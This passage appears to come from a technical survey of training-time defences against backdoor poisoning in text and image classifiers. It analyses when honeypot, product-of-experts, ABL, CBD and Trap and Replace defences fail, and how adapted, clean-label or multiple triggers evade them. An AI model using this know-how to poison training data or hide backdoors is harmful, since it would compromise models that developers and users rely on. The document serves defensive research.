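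Two methods from 2026 try to reduce this leakage. *Inoculation Adapters* reports no new accidental triggers in three experiments where inoculation prompting created them. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues instead select a small set of clean examples and pair them with varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted behaviour. The other examples keep the inoculation prompt. In the main experiments, the clean examples made up 5% of the data, but the researchers repeated them to fill 25% of the training positions. Leakage was lower than with ordinary inoculation in all six setups.

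The "backdoor" in that study is the inoculation prompt itself, and the unwanted behaviour appeared in most of the training examples, unlike in an attack with a rare, secret trigger. The method also depends on keeping bad examples out of the clean set, since leakage rose substantially when Dymkiewicz and colleagues put some in. Accidentally giving the inoculation prompt to clean examples had little effect on leakage, so a defender can leave doubtful examples out of the clean set. But a poisoned response that looks harmless could still end up in it.

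## Conditions under which the defences succeed or fail

Inoculation prompting uses a single model, but most of the other defences train two: a biased model that should learn only the trigger, and a main model that should learn only the task. These defences can fail if the biased model misses the trigger, if both models learn it, or if the biased model learns part of the task. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) has only one model, but its isolated set can lead to similar failures. The set may lack poisoned samples, unlearning it may not break the link between trigger and label, or it may contain clean samples that the model then unlearns.

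### Three failures in numbers

The following table uses invented probabilities for three film reviews under a product of experts with $\beta = 1$. The attacker has labelled two scathing reviews "positive", and the third is an ordinary review with its correct label. The first three columns of numbers give the probability of each review's training label. The push is the size of the gradient on the main model's logit for that label.

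| Failure | Review | Biased model | Main model | Combined | Push on main model | Push in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed trigger | Poisoned | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Shared trigger | Poisoned | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.10 |
| Absorbed task | Clean | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.60 |

When the biased model misses the trigger, it classifies the review by its wording and gives the attacker's label a low probability. The pair then makes a larger error than the main model alone, so the defence pushes the main model towards the backdoor harder than ordinary training would. When both models have learned the trigger, the pair makes almost no error, so training barely changes either model, and the backdoor remains in the main model after the developer discards the biased one. In the last row, the pair classifies an ordinary review correctly, so training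 corrects the main model only weakly, even though it would misclassify the review by itself.

All three failures have occurred in experiments. The honeypot missed the trigger after a short warm-up, and TR's main branch also learned the trigger without the additional losses. The biased model in Learning from Failure learned the task from examples without a shortcut.

The main model's ASR is high both when the biased model misses the trigger and when both models learn it. The biased model's ASR can be used to tell these failures apart, because it is low in the first case and high in the second. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* plots ASR during training for both of TR's branches. Clean accuracy usually looks normal in both cases and falls only when the biased model learns the task itself.

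### Trigger complexity and the capacity of the biased model

The honeypot and DPoE build their biased models from a few lower layers, TR uses a small side branch, and CBD uses a larger network trained for about five epochs. A small model can miss a trigger that is too complex for it to represent. A larger model can represent more triggers but may not learn a complex one in so few epochs.

Making the biased model larger doesn't always help. TR failed against WaNet both when its side branch was too small and when it was too large. The TR paper attributes the first failure to the side branch missing the trigger and the second to both branches learning it. This explanation is plausible, but the paper's wording is muddled because it lists the standard two-block branch among those that are too weak, even though only that version worked.

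The right size for the biased model also depends on how its predictions are combined with the main model's. A very confident biased model exposes the main model to the trigger under TR's entropy weights but protects it under a product of experts. This protection may be why deeper trigger-only models slightly improved Nested PoE.

Extra training of the biased model is less likely to reduce clean accuracy when that model is small. When Tang and colleagues extended the honeypot's warm-up from 400 to 2,000 steps, clean accuracy fell only from 94.50% to 94.15% on SST-2 and from 94.26% to 94.12% on IMDB. The first layer contains little information about sentiment, so the honeypot can learn little of the task. CBD's biased model has no such limit, and training it for too long can reduce the main model's accuracy.

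The difficulty of the real task also matters, since a trigger is a shortcut only if it is easier to learn than the task. TR's side branch learned triggers faster on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The TR paper suggests this is because a pattern shared by the poisoned images stands out more when the images come from 100 classes instead of ten.

### How many poisoned samples, and what share of the data

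If triggers are rare, the biased model has fewer chances to learn them before the main model starts training. On SST-2, the honeypot's warm-up was too short at 200 steps and long enough at 400. With a 5% poison rate and batches of 32, the honeypot had processed about 320 poisoned samples by step 200 and 640 by step 400. If it needs as many poisoned samples at a 1% poison rate, the warm-up would have to last roughly 1,000 to 2,000 steps.

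The honeypot trains on each poisoned sample once during a one-epoch warm-up. Under this estimate, the number of poisoned samples would matter more than their share, as it did for the attacks on large language models that worked with 250 documents. However, the honeypot reduced the ASR from 90.14% to 7.56% when Tang and colleagues used the smallest number of poisoned samples that kept the undefended model's ASR above 90%. They don't state how many samples this was. The number may still have been in the hundreds, or the honeypot may learn faster than the estimate implies.

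A high poison rate makes the trigger easier for the biased model to learn, but it also strengthens any remaining push on the main model towards the target label. CBD's ASR rose with the poison rate, while Nested PoE's fell slightly when the rate doubled. TR kept the ASR near zero in most tests at poison rates between 1% and 50%. One likely reason for the difference between CBD and TR is that CBD's sample weights only weaken the push towards the target label, whereas TR's prediction loss also pushes the main branch away from it, so each additional poisoned image strengthens both effects.

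At the lowest poison rate, 1%, TR kept the ASR low against BadNets and Blend, but clean accuracy was somewhat lower than at higher rates. The researchers explain that such a weak trigger is harder to distinguish from easy clean features, so the side branch learns some of those features too. Clean accuracy also fell at very high rates for WaNet and Dynamic. These attacks add triggers to further images without changing their labels, so at a 50% poison rate only 30% of the images remain free of triggers with WaNet and 40% with Dynamic.

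### Flipped and unchanged labels

A flipped label contradicts the content of the example, which helps many defences recognise the poison. The biased model predicts the flipped label from the trigger, while a good main model predicts a different label from the content. In a clean-label attack, the label is correct, so both models can predict it confidently, one from the trigger and the other from the content.

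The honeypot's selection rule shows the difference. It excludes a sample if the honeypot's loss on it is less than 0.1 times the main model's. The table assumes that the honeypot has learned the trigger and gives every poisoned sample's label a probability of 0.98. It also assumes that the method averages the main model's loss separately for each sample.

| Poisoned sample | Main model's probability for the label | Ratio of losses | Main model trains on it |
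|---|---|---|---|
| Either attack, at the start | 0.50 | 0.03 | No |
| Flipped label, later | 0.05 | 0.007 | No |
| Unchanged label, later | 0.95 | 0.39 | Yes |

A clean-label sample gets past the defence once the main model has learned to classify it by its content. The immediate harm is small, because a model that already gives the label a probability of 0.95 is pushed by only 0.05. But these pushes could add up over many samples, and nothing in the data counteracts them. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Graf and colleagues tested a clean-label attack, so the evidence on such attacks comes mainly from images.

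In a clean-label attack, the main model can fit the poisoned samples without the trigger, so it is less likely to learn the trigger. In TR's experiments, with 10% of the target class poisoned, the SIG attack had an ASR of 48.18% on an undefended model, and CL, another clean-label attack, had 1.78%. With half of the class poisoned, TR stopped CL with every size of side branch tested. The TR paper suggests that capturing only part of such a weak trigger is enough. The attacker also can't poison more samples than the target class contains, which is 1% of the data in CIFAR-100 and about 0.1% in ImageNet-1K.

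More effective clean-label triggers are a serious problem for these defences. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 image defences on the same attacks. On CIFAR-100, NAD and PDB reduced the ASR of simple patch and overlay triggers to 1% or less, with clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. Narcissus, a clean-label attack with an optimised trigger, was much harder to stop. AIBD and Metasift achieved a low ASR against it only by reducing clean accuracy to single digits. Trap and Replace, the earlier defence that discards a network's classification head, offered a better compromise, with an ASR of about 22% and clean accuracy of about 53%.

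### One trigger or several

With several triggers in the data, a biased model can learn one and miss another. For example, a honeypot might give the attacker's label a probability of 0.98 when a review contains a rare word, but 0.30 when the trigger is a writing style. With $q = 0.5$, generalized cross-entropy keeps 99% of the ordinary gradient for the word but only 55% for the style. The loss that makes the honeypot specialise in easy features therefore also slows its learning of the style trigger. If the main model gives the label a probability of 0.5 on the style sample, the honeypot's loss is about 1.7 times the main model's, so the main model trains on that sample.

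ABL could have a similar weakness. It isolates only 1% of the data, and all of those samples might contain whichever trigger the model learns fastest. Unlearning them would break that trigger's link to the target label but leave the other triggers' links intact. A product of experts has an advantage here because it doesn't reduce the gradient on samples that the biased and main models together fit poorly. The biased model can therefore keep learning the harder trigger, although the main model receives the same signal and may learn it first.

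There is little evidence on mixtures of triggers. The main experiments on the honeypot, CBD and TR test one attack at a time. Against a mixture of four triggers, Nested PoE did well only on TREC, although it almost completely stopped a mixture of three on OffensEval. The results for DPoE conflict, so it is hard to tell how much the additional trigger-only models contributed.

### Pre-trained and random starting weights

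A network's starting weights affect whether it learns the task or the trigger more easily. A network with random weights has no useful features for either, so it can learn a simple and consistent trigger first. The full RoBERTa model learns the task first, so a defence that targets whatever it learns earliest picks the wrong samples, as ABL did on RoBERTa. Switching from RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large didn't solve the problem.

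CBD also relies on early learning, and *Secure Transfer Learning* found that it reduced the ASR on pre-trained encoders only by lowering clean accuracy. The honeypot avoids this problem by reading from a lower layer, but it depends on features that pre-training has already put there. In a network with random weights, the lower layers are still changing while the honeypot is learning from them. TR's biased model has its own path from the image, so it doesn't depend on the main branch's features.

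The results for ABL show that whether pre-training helps depends on the defence. It helps a method that looks for triggers in shallow features but hinders one that watches which samples the whole model learns first. The TR paper describes pre-trained models as the easier setting because clean and poisoned samples are already separate at the start.

### Tuning without clean data

A defender who can't measure the attack success rate and tunes only for clean accuracy may choose settings that keep the component meant to capture the trigger from also learning the intended task, but leave the backdoor in place.

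Even an absorbed task can go unnoticed if it affects only a few classes. The TR paper reports accuracy on nine rare traffic signs in GTSRB, each with less than 0.8% of the training images. Average accuracy was 88.95% for a model trained normally on clean data and 88.53% with TR, but the change for individual signs ranged from a gain of ten points to a loss of seven.

The detected poison rate, which Graf and colleagues use when tuning Nested PoE, gives a defender more information but has its own blind spot. It is the share of training samples for which the biased model is confident in the label and the main model isn't. With cut-offs of 0.9 for the biased model and 0.5 for the main model, the three reviews in the first table would produce these results, together with a poisoned review that the defence handles correctly:

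| Outcome | Biased model | Main model | Counts as poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful defence, poisoned review | 0.95 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Missed trigger, poisoned review | 0.30 | 0.50 | No |
| Shared trigger, poisoned review | 0.95 | 0.90 | No |
| Absorbed task, clean review | 0.95 | 0.40 | Yes |

A detection rate near zero could mean that the data is clean, that the biased model missed the trigger, or that both models learned it. A high rate could mean that the defence worked or that the biased model learned the task itself. Graf and colleagues note that a higher cut-off for the biased model excludes more of the difficult clean samples and a lower cut-off for the main model excludes more of the easy ones, but stricter cut-offs leave fewer samples to evaluate. In a dirty-label attack, a defender could resolve part of the ambiguity by reading some of the detected samples to see whether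 their labels are wrong.

### Stress tests by the defences' designers

Some researchers have tested their own defences against attackers who know how the defences work. Tang and colleagues, for example, made a sentence trigger harder for the honeypot to learn while keeping the attack effective against an undefended model.

| Change to the attack | ASR without defence (%) | ASR with honeypot (%) |
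|---|---|---|
| Fewer poisoned samples | 90.14 | 7.56 |
| Less consistent labels | 93.89 | 18.31 |
| Less consistent trigger | 100.00 | 10.23 |
| All three changes | 91.22 | 24.90 |

For comparison, the attack success rate under the honeypot defence was 7.71% for an ordinary sentence trigger on SST-2. The combined attack weakened the defence considerably but didn't defeat it. Requiring the attack to stay effective makes the test more informative, because hiding the trigger from the honeypot can also make it harder for the main model to learn. But the test covers only one kind of trigger and one language model, and the table doesn't report variation between runs.

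TR's designers tested it against three attacks, each optimised in advance on a copy of the network. One was meant to slow the learning of poisoned images, one to keep the trigger out of the side branch, and one to make poisoned images resemble clean ones inside the network. TR reduced the ASR to 0%, 0.01% and 1.90% respectively.

The 0.01% result doesn't show what TR would do if its side branch missed the trigger, because the attack never caused that failure. The manipulation worked as planned on the attacker's copy, where the ASR was 99.84% in the main branch and only 55.59% in the side branch. But when TR trained its own network from new random weights, the side branch again learned the poisoned images early. The CBD paper gives a similar explanation for the weak effect of its own stress test. The tests with a one-block side branch suggest that TR would fail against a complex trigger.

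A defence's designers choose which attacks to test and how much effort to put into them. Their tests can therefore expose a weakness or show that a particular attack fails, but they can't establish a maximum attack success rate (ASR). A more direct test would deliberately cause each failure, for example by preventing the biased model from learning the trigger, and measure how much protection remains. According to Abad and colleagues, about 58% of published defences consider an attacker who knows the defence. They argue that testing against such an attacker isn't enough by itself to show that a defence works.

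### The same defences on other data and networks

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defence papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. A third of the defences act during training. Over 73% of the papers use CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, while only about 20% use ImageNet-1K. In their conclusion, they write that 73% use only the two smaller datasets, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that most papers use three datasets. Only about 5% report running times. The five most commonly tested attacks all date from 2021 or earlier.

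Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K to find out how well defences work outside their original tests. They used four network architectures and five attacks, with poison rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, as well as unpoisoned data. The defences, which included ABL, CBD and Trap and Replace, all used the default settings from their published code. The study covers only images, so it does not test any of the text defences.

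| Averages on CIFAR-100 (%) | No poison | 0.5% poisoned | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBD, ASR | 0.4 | 30.4 | 46.0 | 13.2 | 37.8 |
| CBD, clean accuracy | 44.1 | 48.0 | 59.9 | 46.4 | 40.6 |
| Trap and Replace, ASR | 0.8 | 26.7 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 17.5 |
| Trap and Replace, clean accuracy | 55.3 | 55.2 | 55.2 | 53.3 | 48.4 |
| ABL, clean accuracy | 79.9 | 70.0 | 64.0 | 53.1 | 17.9 |

CBD's original paper reported an ASR of at most 1.1% for four attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 1% poison rate. The average here was 46.0%, which supports the doubt about whether CBD's biased model reliably learns rare triggers in a few epochs, but doesn't prove it, because the dataset, networks and attacks all differ. CBD's clean accuracy on unpoisoned data was also only 44.1%, which suggests that its default settings suit CIFAR-100 poorly even without a backdoor. ABL kept its clean accuracy on unpoisoned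 data but lost most of it at the 20% poison rate.

The averages at different poison rates aren't fully comparable. Narcissus can poison at most 1% of CIFAR-100, so the averages at 5% and 20% apparently leave out one of the hardest attacks. Some defences also failed to finish in certain configurations, so their results are missing from the averages. Abad and colleagues conclude that protection generally gets worse as the poison rate rises, but the attack success rate against Trap and Replace was highest at 0.5%.

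Architecture mattered as much as the attack. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace had an average ASR of about 7% with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and about 51% with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The Trap and Replace paper had found that the size of the replaced head affects the result, so a default head size that suits one architecture may leave the backdoor in the stem of another.

Results also changed with the dataset. Metasift, which acts before training, was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K, with an ASR of at most 1% and clean accuracy between about 66% and 80%. ABL, NAD and Trap and Replace lost almost all their accuracy on that dataset, and PDB didn't finish within the ten-hour limit. On CIFAR-100, however, Metasift's average clean accuracy never exceeded 13%.

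To measure consistency, Abad and colleagues calculate how far a defence's ASR on each dataset lies from its average over all the datasets:

$$\text{MADS} = \frac{1}{E\,|D|}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\big|\text{ASR}_{e,i} - \mu_e\big|.$$

Here $E$ is the number of experimental settings, $|D|$ is the number of datasets, and $\mu_e$ is the average ASR in setting $e$. If a defence has an ASR of 0%, 30% and 60% on three datasets, its score is 20. If it has 90% on all three, its score is 0. A low score therefore means that the ASR is consistent across datasets, even if it is consistently high. Trap and Replace, PDB and I-BAU, which repairs trained models, had the scores closest to zero. But Trap and Replace and I-BAU had almost no clean accuracy left on ImageNet-1K, and a model that classifies almost nothing correctly can easily have a low ASR.

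Abad and colleagues used default settings for every defence. This treated the defences alike, but they acknowledge that it probably made several look worse than they could be. Results in the original papers may be too favourable if the designers tuned settings on datasets and attacks they already knew. A real defender can't measure the ASR to guide tuning, so may be closer to the default case. The study shows how the published code performs on a new problem without adaptation, but is weaker evidence about whether the underlying mechanisms can work there.

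Chance also affects the results. Abad and colleagues repeated a BadNets attack on CIFAR-100 ten times for each defence, using ResNet-18 and a 0.5% poison rate. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them, so a figure from a single run can be misleading.

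## Telling a trigger from an ordinary strong feature

A training-time defence has to run before anyone knows whether the data is poisoned, so it also acts on clean datasets, where it can do harm by treating a real feature as a trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, no method can use the training data to distinguish a trigger from a naturally occurring feature.

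Many earlier defences treat poisoned samples as outliers, an idea from robust statistics. Methods in that field require knowing roughly how clean data is distributed, for example that extreme values are as rare as in a bell curve, and nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet. A model trained on the result was more likely to predict "cat" whenever they added a hat to another picture. Cats in hats are unusual, but the labels were still correct, so it isn't obvious that a detector should flag them. An attacker may not need to change the data at all. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and deer antlers work in a similar way on CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of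 planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data. Finding a pattern that changes a model's predictions therefore doesn't prove that someone poisoned the data.

### One dataset with two possible histories

Suppose half of 10,000 film reviews are positive. The word "unmissable" occurs in 500 reviews and the token "cf" in another 500, and all 1,000 are positive. They have the same frequency and the same link to the label, so each has a z-score of 22.4.

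An attacker may have added "cf" to 500 favourable reviews, or it may be the sign-off of a fan club whose members only review films they love. The training file can be identical in both cases. An algorithm given only that file must treat "cf" the same way in both, so it will either leave a backdoor in place in the first case or throw away useful evidence in the second.

The difference lies in what happens after training. Liu, Tang and colleagues count a correlation as spurious only if it changes in the test data. The link between "cf" and praise will break if the attacker starts adding the token to scathing reviews, but the training data can't show whether that will happen. A defender needs other knowledge:

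| Extra knowledge | "unmissable" | "cf", if an attacker planted it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the word | Praise | None |
| Reviews from a trusted source | Mostly positive | Absent, or equally common with both labels |
| Origin of the reviews | Hundreds of unrelated accounts | Possibly a few accounts within a short time |

The fan club's sign-off would look suspicious on the first and third tests too. Only a trusted set of reviews that includes some from the club would show that it is genuine.

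A dirty-label attack leaves more evidence, because the rest of each "cf" review is scathing and contradicts its label. But genuine reviews can also seem to contradict their labels. If one group of film fans uses "filthy" and "sick" as praise, a model trained mostly on other people's reviews will classify theirs as negative, so their positive labels will look wrong and "filthy" will look like a trigger.

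Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence depends on an assumption, stated or not. Some defences assume that poisoned samples form a separate group inside the network, and others that the trigger is small. Defences based on shortcuts rely on simplicity bias, assuming that the trigger is easier to learn than the task. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

### Treating the strongest feature as the suspect

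Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature $\phi$ as any yes-or-no property of an input. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be a model's average margin on examples with the feature when its training set contained exactly $k$ other examples with it. The margin is the logit of the example's label minus the largest other logit. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

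$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

If $p$ training examples contain the trigger and each model trains on a random share $\alpha$ of the data, the assumption is that

$$s_{\text{trigger}}(\alpha p) \;\ge\; \delta + s_\phi(\alpha p)$$

for some $\delta > 0$ and every other feature $\phi$ that also occurs in $p$ examples.

Strength can separate words that have the same z-score. In an invented example of a dirty-label attack, a model that has never seen "cf" has a margin of −4 on the poisoned reviews, because their content contradicts their labels. If 500 examples raise the margin to 5, the average strength is 0.018. Reviews with "unmissable" are favourable, so their margin might start at 3 and also reach 5 after 500 examples, for an average strength of 0.004. The test can miss a trigger in a clean-label attack, where "cf" could also start at 3 and score no higher than "unmissable". It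 can also flag an ordinary word, such as the slang word "filthy", which could start at −4 and score as high as a trigger.

The argument for the assumption is that an effective attack must raise the margin from low to high, so at least one additional example must make a large difference. But that difference may not occur at $\alpha p$, where the method measures it. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, a random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and for one trigger, adding another made no difference. Training on 30% of the data instead solved the problem, but Khaddaj and colleagues found the cause by examining the poisoned images, which a defender couldn't identify.

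Nobody can list every possible feature, so the method estimates how much each training image affects the model's margin on every other. For each experiment, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks on random subsets of the data. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the margin on image $z$ from which images were in the training set. If $w_{z,i}$ is the weight of image $i$ in that formula and $n$ is the size of the dataset, the estimated strength of a feature shared by a group $G$ is

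$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{z \in G}\left(\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} w_{z,i} \;-\; \frac{1}{n-|G|}\sum_{i \notin G} w_{z,i}\right).$$

The score is high when the images in a group help the model fit one another much more than other images do. If the trigger is strong enough and the linear formulas are accurate enough, the group of the right size with the highest score is exactly the set of poisoned images. Finding that group is too slow in practice, so the method searches from 1,000 random starting points for each of ten group sizes. It then deletes the images that appear most often in the resulting groups, usually 10% of the dataset, and trains a new model on the rest.

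Khaddaj and colleagues tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10. For comparison, they ran ISPL, a 2021 defence that assumes poisoned samples don't help a model classify clean ones.

| Ranges over the attacks (%) | Poison rate | ASR without defence | ASR with ISPL | ASR with the strength method | Clean accuracy without defence | Clean accuracy with the strength method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, four attacks | 1.5–5 | 50.5–99.2 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–2.3 | 86.2–86.7 | 83.4–85.1 |
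| Clean-label, images altered to be harder to classify, two attacks | 1.5–5 | 15.7–58.6 | 0.7 | 0.8–0.9 | 86.9–87.1 | 83.8–84.9 |
| Clean-label, trigger only, two attacks | 5–10 | 26.1–50.6 | 9.9–26.1 | 3.4–3.6 | 86.9–87.0 | 84.2–84.8 |

ISPL was at least as good in the first two rows and much worse in the third, probably because its assumption fails there. The model can still learn about a class there from a correctly labelled picture with a small trigger. The strength method did well in all three rows, but computing the weights for one dataset took about a day on 16 graphics processors, even with such small images.

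All eight datasets contained a backdoor. Clean data would also have a strongest feature, and the method would still delete its usual share of the images. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because each added photograph quickly improves accuracy on that breed.

### Spare capacity in the model

Whether poisoning can work depends partly on the model. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, analyse a two-class task in which some classifier $h^*$ labels everything correctly. The attacker takes examples of one class, applies a patch that doesn't change their true label, and labels them as the other class. The learner then chooses, from a set $\mathcal{H}$ that includes $h^*$, a classifier with the fewest training errors.

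Memorization capacity measures how much the model can learn on top of the real task. It is the largest number $k$ of separate sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ such that, for every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, some classifier $\hat{h}$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$\hat{h}(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad P_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(\hat{h}(x) = h^*(x)\big) = 1,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of clean data. The model can thus give each set any label without making errors on ordinary inputs.

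Suppose a linear classifier has one weight for each of 10,000 words, but clean reviews use only 8,000 of them. The other 2,000 weights don't affect clean reviews, so the capacity is at least 2,000. If "cf" is one of the unused words, an attacker can use poisoning to set its weight without changing clean accuracy.

Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack exists if the capacity is at least 1, counting only sets that the attacker can create with the available patches. A capacity of $k$ allows $k$ attacks at once. At a capacity of zero, no attack can succeed under their definition of success, which requires a classifier that fits both the clean and poisoned data perfectly. The number of poisoned samples sufficient for an attack doesn't depend on the amount of clean data. This is consistent with the near-constant number that Souly and colleagues measured in language models in 2025.

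The capacity is zero for some linear classifiers when clean data fills the whole input space, because any change to the decision boundary would misclassify some clean inputs. Other classifiers can have capacity above zero even then. For example, some classifiers divide the line from 0 to 1 into stretches with alternating labels. If clean data covers the whole line and the correct labels switch twice, a model that can switch up to ten times has a capacity of at least four. Large neural networks can fit random labels, so their capacity is presumably far above zero.

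These theorems show when an attack is possible, but not which feature in a dataset is the trigger. For detection, Manoj and Blum assume that the learner knows the set $\mathcal{F}$ of possible patches and can minimise the robust loss

$$L(\hat{h}, S) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim S}\Big[\sup_{\text{patch} \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{h}(\text{patch}(x)) \neq y\}\Big].$$

Robust loss counts an example as an error if any patch makes the classifier's output differ from the example's label. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 reviews has 5,000 negative ones, and an attacker adds "cf" to 500 of these and relabels them as positive. A classifier that uses only the content gets those 500 wrong, for a robust loss of 5%. One that follows the trigger has a loss of 45%, because inserting "cf" flips its output on the remaining 4,500 negative reviews. Unless the model can memorise individual poisoned reviews,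 the loss can't get close to zero, and the learner can then reject the dataset as corrupted. In a test on handwritten digits, the robust training loss rose with the share of poisoned images.

The set of patches supplies the knowledge missing from the film reviews, in effect a list of words that never change a review's true label. The list would include "cf" but not "unmissable". Even with the right list, a loss of 5% is alarming only if a clean dataset would give a loss near zero. BERT misclassifies about 9% of ordinary test sentences from SST-2, so natural errors and wrong labels could hide an attack of this size.

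Under similar assumptions, Manoj and Blum show that, with enough clean data, a method for filtering out poisoned samples can be turned into a method for learning a model that resists every patch, and vice versa. DPoE and TR don't delete samples, but a version of either that resisted every patch could therefore be used to find the poisoned ones.

### The cost when nobody has attacked

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* measured how much accuracy defences lose on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. The second column gives clean accuracy when BadNets had poisoned 10% of the data.

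| Accuracy on clean test images (%) | Trained on unpoisoned data | Trained on data poisoned with BadNets |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.19 | 90.46 |
| TR | 90.37 | 89.85 |
| ASD | 85.96 | 84.58 |
| CBD | 84.51 | 87.46 |
| V&B | 84.37 | 88.28 |
| ESTI | 82.22 | 88.92 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) | 70.35 | 86.11 |
| DBD | 70.10 | 86.94 |

Several defences did better on poisoned data than on clean data. The TR paper explains that methods which split the dataset, including ABL, DBD and ESTI, always treat some samples as poisoned. Without an attack, all the images ABL isolates are clean, so the model unlearns correct labels. CBD doesn't split the data, but without a trigger its biased model can only learn easy parts of the real task. The main model then trains to differ from that biased model.

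The size of these losses is uncertain. The original papers on ABL and CBD reported much smaller losses, and Abad and colleagues' results on unpoisoned CIFAR-100 rank the two defences in the reverse order.

Even a moderate loss of accuracy matters because a developer who routinely uses a defence incurs that loss on every dataset. Based on the table's figures, a model trained with ABL would make about 2,080 more errors per 10,000 images. If one dataset in 100 were poisoned, the developer would accept those errors on 99 clean datasets to stop one backdoor.

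### Useful shortcuts and rare classes

Losing a shortcut sometimes improves a model. The pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals by a metal token would probably work better at new hospitals without that cue. But the token helped predict pneumonia at the original hospitals, so accuracy on their scans would drop. Since clean accuracy on data from the same source can't show whether a loss is harmful or useful, researchers can test on data from another source to find out.

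Unlike a trigger, antlers are real evidence that an animal is a deer, in new photographs as well as the training ones. A classifier should use them together with the rest of the animal, so that adding antlers to a picture of a horse doesn't change its answer. A product of experts doesn't separate the two kinds of feature, so it can reduce learning from antlers as it does from a trigger.

Rare features are the hardest to protect. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that many features that matter for generalisation occur in only a few training examples. They discuss certified defences, which guarantee that changing a fixed number of training examples can't alter a prediction. A guarantee covering 50 examples stops an attacker from planting a backdoor with 50 poisoned samples, but it also stops the model from learning to recognise a rare breed from 50 genuine photographs. Other defences, such as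 BaDLoss and moderate fitting, have a similar problem and offer no guarantee.

TR may do less harm to rare classes. Its designers argue that the small side branch can't learn these classes and misclassifies their examples, which leaves the main branch to learn them. But their test on rare traffic signs used models trained on poisoned data, so the results don't show what happens to rare classes when there is no trigger for the side branch to learn.

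Having someone read the suspicious samples helps only if the reader understands them. A reader who doesn't know that "filthy" can be praise would mistake the fans' reviews for poison and remove them.
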